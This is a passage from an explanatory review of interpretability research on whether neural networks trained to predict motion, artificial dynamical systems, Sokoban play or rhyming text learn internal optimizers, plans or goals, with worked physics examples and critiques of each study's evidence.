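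Translating a network into ordinary code would make it easier to tell whether it searches. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts Python programs from the weights of transformers trained on tasks that include free fall and a damped oscillator. On a gravity task, the network used attention to select the relevant variables and combined them in the correct order. These networks were "Discrete Transformers", which are specially designed to make the translation possible, so ordinary transformers might compute the same motion differently.

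### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

Orbits are a harder test than springs because the force depends on distance in a more complicated way. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the squared error from assuming that the planets stay where they are.

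To find out whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, Vafa and colleagues developed a test called an inductive bias probe. Unlike an ordinary probe, it examines how the network generalizes when it learns something new:

1. Choose a hypothesis about what the network tracks. Here it was the Newtonian state, which consists of the relative positions, relative velocities and masses of the bodies.
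2. Invent a small task whose answers depend only on that state. Vafa and colleagues labelled 100 examples using a randomly chosen linear function of it.
3. Train a copy of the network briefly on this task and record its answers for new orbits.
4. Repeat with many such tasks, and check whether orbits in similar states get similar answers.

A network that already organized orbits by their Newtonian state should generalize on each new task much as a simple model does when it receives the state directly. This network did not, and its outputs were often similar for very different states and different for similar ones.

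Vafa and colleagues then retrained the network to predict the force on each planet. They supplied 1 per cent of the true forces for the planets of our own solar system, and the network predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, they used a program that searches for formulas to find the law of gravity implied by the network's predictions. The program found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's, in which the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r². In one sample, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When given predictions from a simple model that received the true state, the program recovered Newton's law all five times.

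The comparison put the transformer at some disadvantage because it received only positions, while the simple model received the masses. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by providing two force values for each system in the larger test. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where the mass ratio can be inferred from the motions, and the implied law was again wrong.

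The masses also cannot explain errors in the direction of the force, because the force always points at the other body. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer of almost the same size on 100,000 orbits, then retrained it on 25 force values per orbit. The predicted and true directions agreed only weakly, averaging 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. A version that used positions relative to the star and also learned to predict changes in its own activations for each body reached 0.54. The failure therefore depends partly on the training method, though each score comes from a single training run.

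These results count weakly against whole-path optimization as well as against a learned force law. To calculate the action of an orbit, a network needs the potential energy, and the force is the slope of the potential energy. A network that compared the actions of different orbits should therefore have learned forces fairly easily. The evidence is weak because it comes from what the network learns when trained further, which may differ from what it does when it predicts an orbit.

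When Vafa and colleagues applied their test to the board game Othello, networks trained to predict moves tended to confuse different boards that allow the same legal moves. The networks preserved distinctions that matter for the next move better than other distinctions, which is roughly what one would expect if training rewards only the next prediction.

### An ellipse or a force

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure on orbits to the way Vafa and colleagues encoded positions. Vafa and colleagues divided each axis into 7,000 bins and gave the transformer bin labels instead of numerical coordinates. Each bin started with an unrelated list of random values, so the network had to learn from the data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. After training, the best linear map from these lists to the true coordinates had an R² of only 0.86, and it could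 place points that are close together in space far apart. Liu and colleagues argue that without reliable distances, the network could not work out the force.

They found that using fewer bins or more data improved the map. Feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers removed the problem, but small errors then built up when the network predicted from its own predictions, and the predicted planet could fall into the sun or fly off into space. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network more tolerant of such errors. With both changes, it predicted orbits better than the best version with bins.

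Even then, it did not encode the force precisely. That happened only when Liu and colleagues restricted the network to the two most recent positions. They probed for the force and for the numbers that describe the orbit's ellipse, such as its length and width, with these results:

| Quantity | R² with 2 past positions | R² with 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
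| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The first network is called Newtonian and the second Keplerian, after Johannes Kepler, who discovered that planets move in ellipses before anyone had a law of force. The Keplerian network made better long-term predictions.

The Newtonian result is not very surprising. Write **r** for the planet's position relative to the sun and r for its distance, in units where the sun's pull is 1/r². The step-by-step rule is then approximately

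**r**(n+1) = 2**r**(n) − **r**(n−1) − Δt² **r**(n)/r(n)³

A network given two positions can get the first two terms by simple arithmetic, but to get the last one it has to calculate the force or something close to it. Limiting the network to two positions therefore comes close to imposing a step-by-step method. The result shows that a transformer can learn such a method, but gives little evidence about which method it would learn without the restriction.

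With 100 positions, a network has another option. Every point on an elliptical orbit with the sun at the origin satisfies

r = p − ax − by

where p, a and b are constants that fix the ellipse's size, elongation and direction. Suppose a planet passes through (0.5, 0), (0, 0.75) and (−1.5, 0), where its distances from the sun are 0.5, 0.75 and 1.5. Putting these into the formula gives three equations, whose solution is p = 0.75, a = 0.5 and b = 0. The network can then continue along the ellipse, using Kepler's rule that the line from the sun sweeps out equal areas in equal times to determine how far the planet gets. More positions make the fit less sensitive to errors in any one of them, which explains the better long predictions.

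This method uses the shape of the whole orbit, but it uses neither a force law nor an extremal principle. The network can fit the ellipse and continue it without computing the force that turns the planet. It also computes no action, because it never compares the real orbit with alternatives that break the laws of motion, and it uses no information from the future. If the network fits the ellipse by least squares, it does carry out an optimization, but it minimizes the mismatch with positions it has already seen.

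It is less certain that the network predicts this way, because Liu and colleagues used only linear probes and did not intervene on the activations. The network could encode the ellipse as a by-product without using it to predict, as seems to have happened with the multistep and Taylor intermediates for the spring. One could test this by changing the encoded elongation of the orbit and checking whether the later predicted positions move onto the new ellipse.

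Their explanation of the earlier failure also seems incomplete. They looked for a linear map in the transformer's first layer, and acknowledge that the transformer might store positions in a non-linear form. Since it predicted positions so accurately, it must have recovered finer distinctions between them somewhere. In their own networks, correct coordinates were not enough to produce a precise encoding of the force. Vafa and colleagues also tested whether the network could apply the force to a new task, which may be hard even when the force can be decoded from the network.

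Christou and colleagues trained one version of their transformer to output the planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, while learning to predict positions. When this version predicted 128 steps from 32, its squared error was 0.14 square astronomical units, compared with 1.08 for the plain version. It did not use the angular momentum output when predicting, so the training must have changed the predictor itself. A version with built-in geometry had an even smaller error, 0.06, but its predictions conserved angular momentum less well.

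The benefit may not come entirely from conservation either. In a further comparison with five training runs, the angular-momentum version beat the plain one every time, but it beat a version that had to report a non-conserved quantity in only three runs. Christou and colleagues also supplied the angular momentum as a label, so the experiment cannot show that prediction alone leads a network to discover it.

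### Energy inside a language model

Language models can also continue a series of numbers without special training on motion. In *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, Song, Bae and colleagues (2025) gave the language model Qwen3-14B the positions of three masses connected by springs, written as text. The model predicted the third mass's position for 32 steps, given the true positions of the other two at each step. Its predictions improved as the history in the prompt grew from 32 steps to 512.

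They then found that many individual activations correlated with the kinetic, potential or total energy, most strongly in the middle layers. The strongest correlations were with the Lagrangian. In successful predictions, activations that correlated better with the energies also tended to have more influence on the predicted digits. This relationship was weak or absent in failed predictions, where the model usually settled on a nearly constant position.

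The result for the Lagrangian may sound like evidence of least action, but there is a simpler explanation. Write T for the kinetic energy, V for the potential energy and E for their sum. Then

L = T − V = E − 2V

Since the energy E is constant along each motion, the Lagrangian falls as the potential energy rises, and vice versa. Within a single motion, an activation that tracks one perfectly also tracks the other. An activation's correlations with the two can differ in strength only because Song and colleagues pooled motions with different energies. The Lagrangian at one moment also differs from the action, which is the Lagrangian's integral over time.

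The correlation with total energy is also hard to interpret because Song and colleagues analyzed only 20 successful predictions. With only 20 energies to match and 5,120 activations in each layer of the model, some activations will match by chance. Random numbers are a fair comparison only if they, like energy, stay constant throughout each motion. The prompt also described the model as a physics simulator and the data as coming from masses on springs, so the model may have used physics from its training text instead of inferring energy from the numbers.

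Song and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much a tiny change in each activation would affect the output. They, too, did not change the activations themselves. Gradients give better evidence of influence than correlation alone, but they do not show what would happen if the encoded energy were different.

Even if a better experiment showed that a network uses energy, that would not make energy its objective. The network could, for instance, use the thrown ball's 50 joules to calculate the ball's speed from its height, which involves no comparison of alternatives. Energy would also be a poor guide for choosing among alternatives, because it is the same at every height, and minimizing it would give the wrong motion, as with the weight on the spring.

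Even changing the energy encoded in a network might not show whether the network uses that energy as a fact or as the target of a search for a flight. If researchers raised the encoded energy to 72 joules, both kinds of network would predict a peak of 7.2 metres instead of 5. To tell them apart, researchers would have to find the other flights that the searching network evaluated and rejected.

### Probes for the action and the endpoint

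None of these studies probed a transformer for the action of a path, or for an endpoint that it had inferred before predicting the steps in between. No published study appears to have probed for the action. The closest result is the correlation with the Lagrangian in Qwen3-14B.

A successful probe would need careful interpretation, because other quantities that the network encodes can determine the action of the true path, as the launch speed does for the thrown ball. In the units that Liu and colleagues used, the action of a planet of unit mass over one full orbit is 3π√A, where A is half the length of the ellipse. Over the range of orbits in their data, √A is so nearly linear in A that a linear probe that read A perfectly would also read the action with an R² of about 0.99. The Keplerian network encodes A very well, so a probe should easily decode the action of the true orbit from it.

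Endpoints raise the same difficulty. If a ball has height y and upward velocity v, its height one second later is y + v − 5. A linear probe can therefore read the future height from any network that linearly encodes the present height and velocity. To show that the network uses this future height as an endpoint, researchers would have to change it without changing the encoded present height and velocity, then check whether the predicted path in between bends towards the new value.

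The training task also matters. These transformers all learned to predict forward from the past, but an internal search would be most useful for filling in the motion between a given start and end, which none of them had to do.

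## Optimization and planning found inside trained predictors

The best evidence that training on prediction can produce an optimizer comes from transformers that learned to predict artificial dynamical systems. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, 2023) generated sequences in which a matrix W turns each state into the next, with a little random noise added. They drew a new W for every sequence, so the transformer had to infer each sequence's rule from its earlier states. They hypothesized that it does this by gradient descent, the same method that trains its weights, but within a single pass through its layers and using only the current sequence.

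### Fitting a rule to the sequence so far

The hypothesis specifies an internal objective. For any candidate rule Φ, it is the squared error that the rule would have made on the transitions already seen:

L(Φ) = ½ Σ |s(n+1) − Φs(n)|²

Here s(n) is the nth state. The network improves Φ by gradient descent on L, then multiplies the latest state by Φ to predict the next one.

Suppose the sequence is the speed of a body slowed by drag: 8, 4 and then 2 metres per second. Φ is a single number, and L(Φ) = ½(4 − 8Φ)² + ½(2 − 4Φ)². L is lowest at Φ = 0.5, which predicts a next speed of 1. Starting from Φ = 0 with a step size of 1/160, the first three steps of gradient descent bring Φ to 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375, so the predicted speed rises from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875.

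An attention layer can carry out one of these steps without ever writing down Φ. Starting from Φ = 0, the prediction after one step of size η is

η Σ s(n+1) [s(n) · s(latest)]

The bracket measures how similar an earlier state is to the latest one. Attention makes the same kind of comparison, then adds up information from earlier positions in proportion to the result. Here, the layer only has to add up the states that followed each earlier state, weighted by that earlier state's similarity to the latest one. For the slowing body, this gives (4 × 8 × 2 + 2 × 4 × 2)/160 = 0.5, as before. If the network already has a rule, the layer adds up that rule's errors instead and uses the total to correct the prediction.

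The construction requires linear attention, which omits the usual step that makes the attention weights positive and sum to one. It also requires each position to hold both a state and the one before it, so that the layer has access to which state followed which.

### How closely trained transformers match

Von Oswald and colleagues first trained a single layer of linear attention on states that were already paired. The layer learned almost exactly the weights that the gradient step requires, and its error matched that of one gradient step with the best step size and starting rule. This is their strongest result, because one can read the method directly from the weights.

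Plain gradient descent is slow when a state contains several numbers, because a step size that suits one direction is too large or too small for another. For deeper networks, they therefore proposed an algorithm that spends most of its layers rescaling the latest state to correct for this, then takes one gradient step. They compared it with ordinary transformers, which had standard attention and received the states one at a time:

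- A probe could recover the previous state almost perfectly from the output of the first layer, so the networks had learned to pair the states themselves.
- Probes for the next state and for the rescaled latest state became more accurate in later layers and with longer sequences.
- Replacing any attention layer after the first with a linear one, trained to imitate it, barely changed the error when the states had enough dimensions.
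- The error of a seven-layer transformer fell with the length of the sequence almost exactly as the error of seven steps of the algorithm did. A three-layer transformer matched three steps.

Von Oswald and colleagues tuned the algorithm to perform as well as possible rather than to imitate the transformers, which makes the match in error more impressive. But different methods can make errors of the same size, and the next state should become easier to decode from layer to layer in any network that refines a guess. The probe for the rescaled state is more specific to their algorithm, but they did not test whether altering that state changed the predictions accordingly.

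The match also held for systems with hidden variables, where the networks combined several past observations into one longer state. It held for non-linear systems too, where early layers computed suitable non-linear functions of the state and later layers fitted a linear rule to them.

### When the gradient step appears

A transformer may be able to carry out gradient descent without learning to do so in training. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proves that training one layer of linear attention on sequences without noise leads it to carry out a step of gradient descent if the weights start in a suitable diagonal pattern and the first state comes from a distribution with certain symmetries. Independent random numbers with an average of zero satisfy the condition on the first state. When that condition fails, the trained layer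 generally does something other than plain gradient descent.

They also proved that the resulting optimizer can predict poorly, because one gradient step does not recover the rule when the first state is drawn from a standard normal distribution. In the slowing body example, a step size of 1/80 gives exactly the right rule for speeds of 8, 4 and 2. But for speeds of 4, 2 and 1, which obey the same law, it gives Φ = 0.125 and predicts a next speed of 0.125 instead of 0.5. A single layer has one fixed step size, which can't suit starting values of every size. The rescaling in deeper networks addresses this.

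Another proposed explanation for how transformers adapt to a sequence is that they look up similar past states and average what followed. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that, on their tasks, this method gets worse as the states gain dimensions, while fitting a rule does not. Other tasks may favour other methods. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studies sequences of discrete symbols generated from random transition probabilities and, as its title indicates, attributes the adaptation to more than one mechanism. Bao, Lai and Gilpin trained transformers on one system and tested them on another, and the transformers seemed to count transitions. *MesaNet* (2025) builds the fitting procedure into the layers of a language model, which then does well on recall tests. Because its designers put the procedure there, it is not evidence that ordinary language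 models learn one.

### Accurate prediction as an end

The optimizer that von Oswald and colleagues describe chooses among rules, not among paths, and never calculates a path's action. It does not require a variational law, and it handles drag as easily as any other motion, though the law of drag as it stands fails Helmholtz's test. The matrices W in their experiments were random ones that keep the length of the state constant. Some such matrices are rotations, like one time step of a frictionless spring with ω = 1, while others are reflections, which Hamilton's equations can never produce. The non-linear systems were random neural networks, and the same fitting procedure works for all of these cases.

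Least-squares fitting may also explain part of what Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark found in transformers trained on springs. Those networks had to use earlier entries in the sequence to work out the one-step update matrix. They could have done this by least squares, though nobody has checked whether they did. Even if they did, the optimization would only find the matrix, and the network would still compute the motion step by step.

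The procedure satisfies most of the criteria for internal optimization. The network produces a series of candidate predictions, each from a rule that fits the past better than the one before. It is less clear whether the network represents an objective, because it calculates only the direction in which L falls, never L itself. The encoded pairs of states define the objective, so altering them should change the prediction to match. The weights of the single-layer network imply this, but von Oswald and colleagues did not test it by intervention.

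The computation is goal-directed only if its objective also concerns an outcome that the output helps bring about. One could argue that accurate prediction is such an outcome, because the internal objective measures accuracy, training rewarded the network for it, and the output determines whether the prediction is accurate.

But L contains only errors on past transitions, and nothing the network outputs can change those. Suppose someone rigs the slowing body so that it stops dead whenever the network predicts a speed of 0, and otherwise moves erratically. A system that knew this and aimed at accuracy would predict 0. The fitting procedure would still predict 1, because halving the speed best fits 8, 4 and 2. Training produced the procedure because it makes accurate predictions, but the procedure does not select outputs for the accuracy they will have. It is better described as an internal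 optimizer without a goal. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, likewise say that this kind of regression is not agentic behaviour, and contrast it with a network that plays a puzzle game.

### Plans in networks that play Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers trained networks to play by reinforcement learning, with a reward that favours solving levels in few moves. They gave the networks no model of the game and no search procedure. But before each move, the networks ran their activations through the same three layers three times, which makes a search easier to learn than in a network that uses each layer once.

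Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes were far more accurate when given the network's activations than when given the raw board. The decoded directions formed connected routes that grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes abandoned a route that turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the network wait five moves before acting, the decoded plans became better predictions of its later moves.

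They then built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its vector for a direction of travel to the activations for a square at the start of the long route. With this change in the last layer, the network moved along the long route in 98.8 per cent of attempts and pushed a box along it in 80.6 per cent. Random changes of similar size succeeded in about 28 and 4 per cent of attempts, respectively.

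Taufeeque and colleagues examined another network with the same design and didn't need probes, because individual activations encoded the direction in which a box would leave each square. The weights extend a route one square at a time, and negative values at walls travel back along a blocked route and erase it. When two routes are equally good, both appear at first, until the more strongly activated one suppresses the other. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active. Erasing what the route activations had stored from earlier moves reduced the share of solved levels by 58 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for the remaining activations.

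They conclude that the network is an agentic mesa-optimizer. There is strong evidence that the network represents alternatives and selects between them, and its moves do bring about the outcome its plans lead to. The evidence about its objective is less complete. The route activations behave somewhat like value estimates, but they leave out the penalty for each move. The network usually selects short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues were able to use this to make it choose the longer of two routes. The interventions described here also changed the plan or how the network selects one. A more direct test of the objective would be to move the encoded position of a target and check whether the network builds a new route to it.

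The reward already specified the goal, and the network's moves determined which positions it received next, so the planning here did not come from learning to predict.

### Planned rhymes in language models

Language models are a closer comparison for motion predictors, because their basic training is also to predict the next item in a fixed sequence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They decoded its activations with a second, more interpretable network that approximates parts of the first. At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, they found activity representing the words "rabbit" and "habit".

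Suppressing "rabbit" at that point made the model more likely to end the line with "habit", and the middle of the line changed to fit the new ending. Lindsey and colleagues also injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. In the carrot couplet, injecting the word worked only at the line break.

They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They also describe their published examples as success cases, since their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of prompts. In *What's the Plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues used a simpler method on 23 openly available models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they averaged its activations over lines with each rhyme and added the difference between the two averages at the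 end of the first line. This changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. For example, steering towards words like "light" changed the end of a line about soaring above from "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light".

The models tested included base versions, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Learning to predict text is therefore enough to produce some planning, without a reward for rhyming. The models were also given the second lines of couplets they had written, without the last word. They completed the lines using a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line had already made that ending more likely.

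Researchers disagree about how much models plan when nobody steers them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) finds that Qwen-3 models often rhyme but use little planning to complete couplets. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts a representation as a plan only if it causes both the planned word and earlier words that prepare for it. Models meet this criterion in simple cases. For example, a representation of "accountant" causes a model to write "an" instead of "a". In couplets, models often settle on a rhyme early but seldom plan far ahead, although steering can elicit more planning. Steering experiments like those of Maar and colleagues may therefore overstate how much models normally plan.

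When a model does plan, its representation of an ending guides the words that lead to it, as goal-directed computation requires. It is less clear whether the model searches among possible endings. Lindsey and colleagues found that it represented two candidate words at once, but they did not find a quantity that ranks them. The ending may also be a goal of the writer the model imitates rather than of the model itself, just as the wish to win would belong to a simulated chess player.

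### Goals supplied by a prompt

Other experiments give a language model a task and look for the goal in its activations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies GPT-OSS-20B as it moves towards a goal square in a text maze. A non-linear probe reconstructed a rough map from the model's activations, which showed the approximate positions of the player and the goal but was vague about walls. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze would have been correct on the decoded map. This suggests that the model often headed for the goal with a wrong idea of where things were.

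A second probe tried to read the next ten moves from the model's activations. After the model had written out its reasoning, the probe identified the next move 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It got the first five moves all correct in only about 7 per cent of cases, using activations recorded before the reasoning. Changing the activations of a single layer did not alter the model's moves, and changing all layers together altered them only at certain positions in the text. Arghal and colleagues therefore leave open whether the decoded maps and plans cause the behaviour. Objects that resemble goals also affected the model's moves. Given two equally short routes, it picked up a useless key in 67 per cent of runs, perhaps because keys usually matter in the games that people write about.

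*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger causal evidence. The researchers gave the coding model Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct lists of two to four small programming tasks, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. They identified 122 attention heads whose output encodes the next task. To read this encoding, they inserted it into a separate run of the model and asked which operation was under way. Encodings taken three tokens (short pieces of text) before the code for a task began produced the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time.

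Transplanting the encoding from a Python program into a C++ program made the model carry out the same task in C++ in up to 96 per cent of cases. The encoding therefore specifies the task without determining the exact text of the program that performs it. In another intervention, changing what a larger set of 250 heads read from the task description made the model switch to the substituted task about 94 per cent of the time.

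The model does not keep this encoding while it works. It appears to reread the instructions repeatedly, compare them with the code written so far, and work out what remains. Sen Sharma and colleagues note that this counts as having a goal on some philosophical accounts but not on those that require a single lasting intention. They also found that models of this size do not reliably persist through obstacles. By the criteria for goal-directed computation, the study shows a represented outcome that guides the output, but not a search through alternatives. The goal came from the prompt, and the model had learned from code and instructions that people wrote for a purpose.

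### Data from physics and data from agents

Researchers have found the clearest plans in networks that learned from agents, while the networks trained on physical or artificial systems estimate a rule and apply it. The source of the data may explain this difference, but the cases also differ in other ways.

| | Von Oswald's artificial systems | Sokoban | Couplets, base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the training data | Random equations | The network's own play | Mostly human writing |
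| Reward for reaching a goal | No | Yes | No |
| Information about the ending in the input | None beyond the past states | The targets are visible | The sound of the rhyme |
| Output affects later inputs during training | No | Yes | No |
| What interventions changed | Not tested | The route | The last word and the words before it |

Couplets are the most useful comparison because base models, like motion predictors, learn from fixed sequences without a reward. The important difference may be whether the ending helps predict what comes before it. A poet who intends to finish with "rabbit" chooses earlier words to suit, so a model that anticipates the ending can predict those words better. A thrown ball's current height and velocity already determine its next height, so knowing where it will land adds nothing, even though the action principle is stated in terms of the path's endpoints.

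A system's final state can help predict its next step even if nothing in the system aims for that state. Suppose a particle moves one step up or down at random, and researchers keep only the recordings in which it finishes two steps above its present position. If four steps remain, three must go up and one down, so the probability that the next step is upward is 75 per cent instead of 50. Representing the final position would therefore help a network trained on such recordings predict the next step.

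Conversely, data from an agent can look exactly like physics. A motor that pulls a weight towards a chosen position, with a force proportional to the distance, produces the same motion as a spring fixed at that position. Training on identical recordings gives identical networks if everything else is the same. The source of the data and the variational form of a law can therefore matter only through the patterns they leave in the data. The fitting procedure shows that an internal optimizer can arise without that form.

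No published study appears to have compared matched predictors trained on systems with and without a goal-directed agent. One could train the same transformer to predict the next state of a pendulum from two sets of recordings. In the first, the pendulum swings freely and the strength of gravity varies between recordings. In the second, a controller that plans ahead swings the pendulum to a target angle, which also varies. Both networks would have to infer a hidden number, which would be an agent's goal only in the second set. Researchers could then change the encoded final angle, as Lindsey and colleagues changed the planned rhyme, and check whether the predicted path shifts towards the new angle. A third set could use random pushes and include only recordings that happen to end at a given angle. This would show whether the network needs data from an agent or only data in which the final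 angle helps predict the path.
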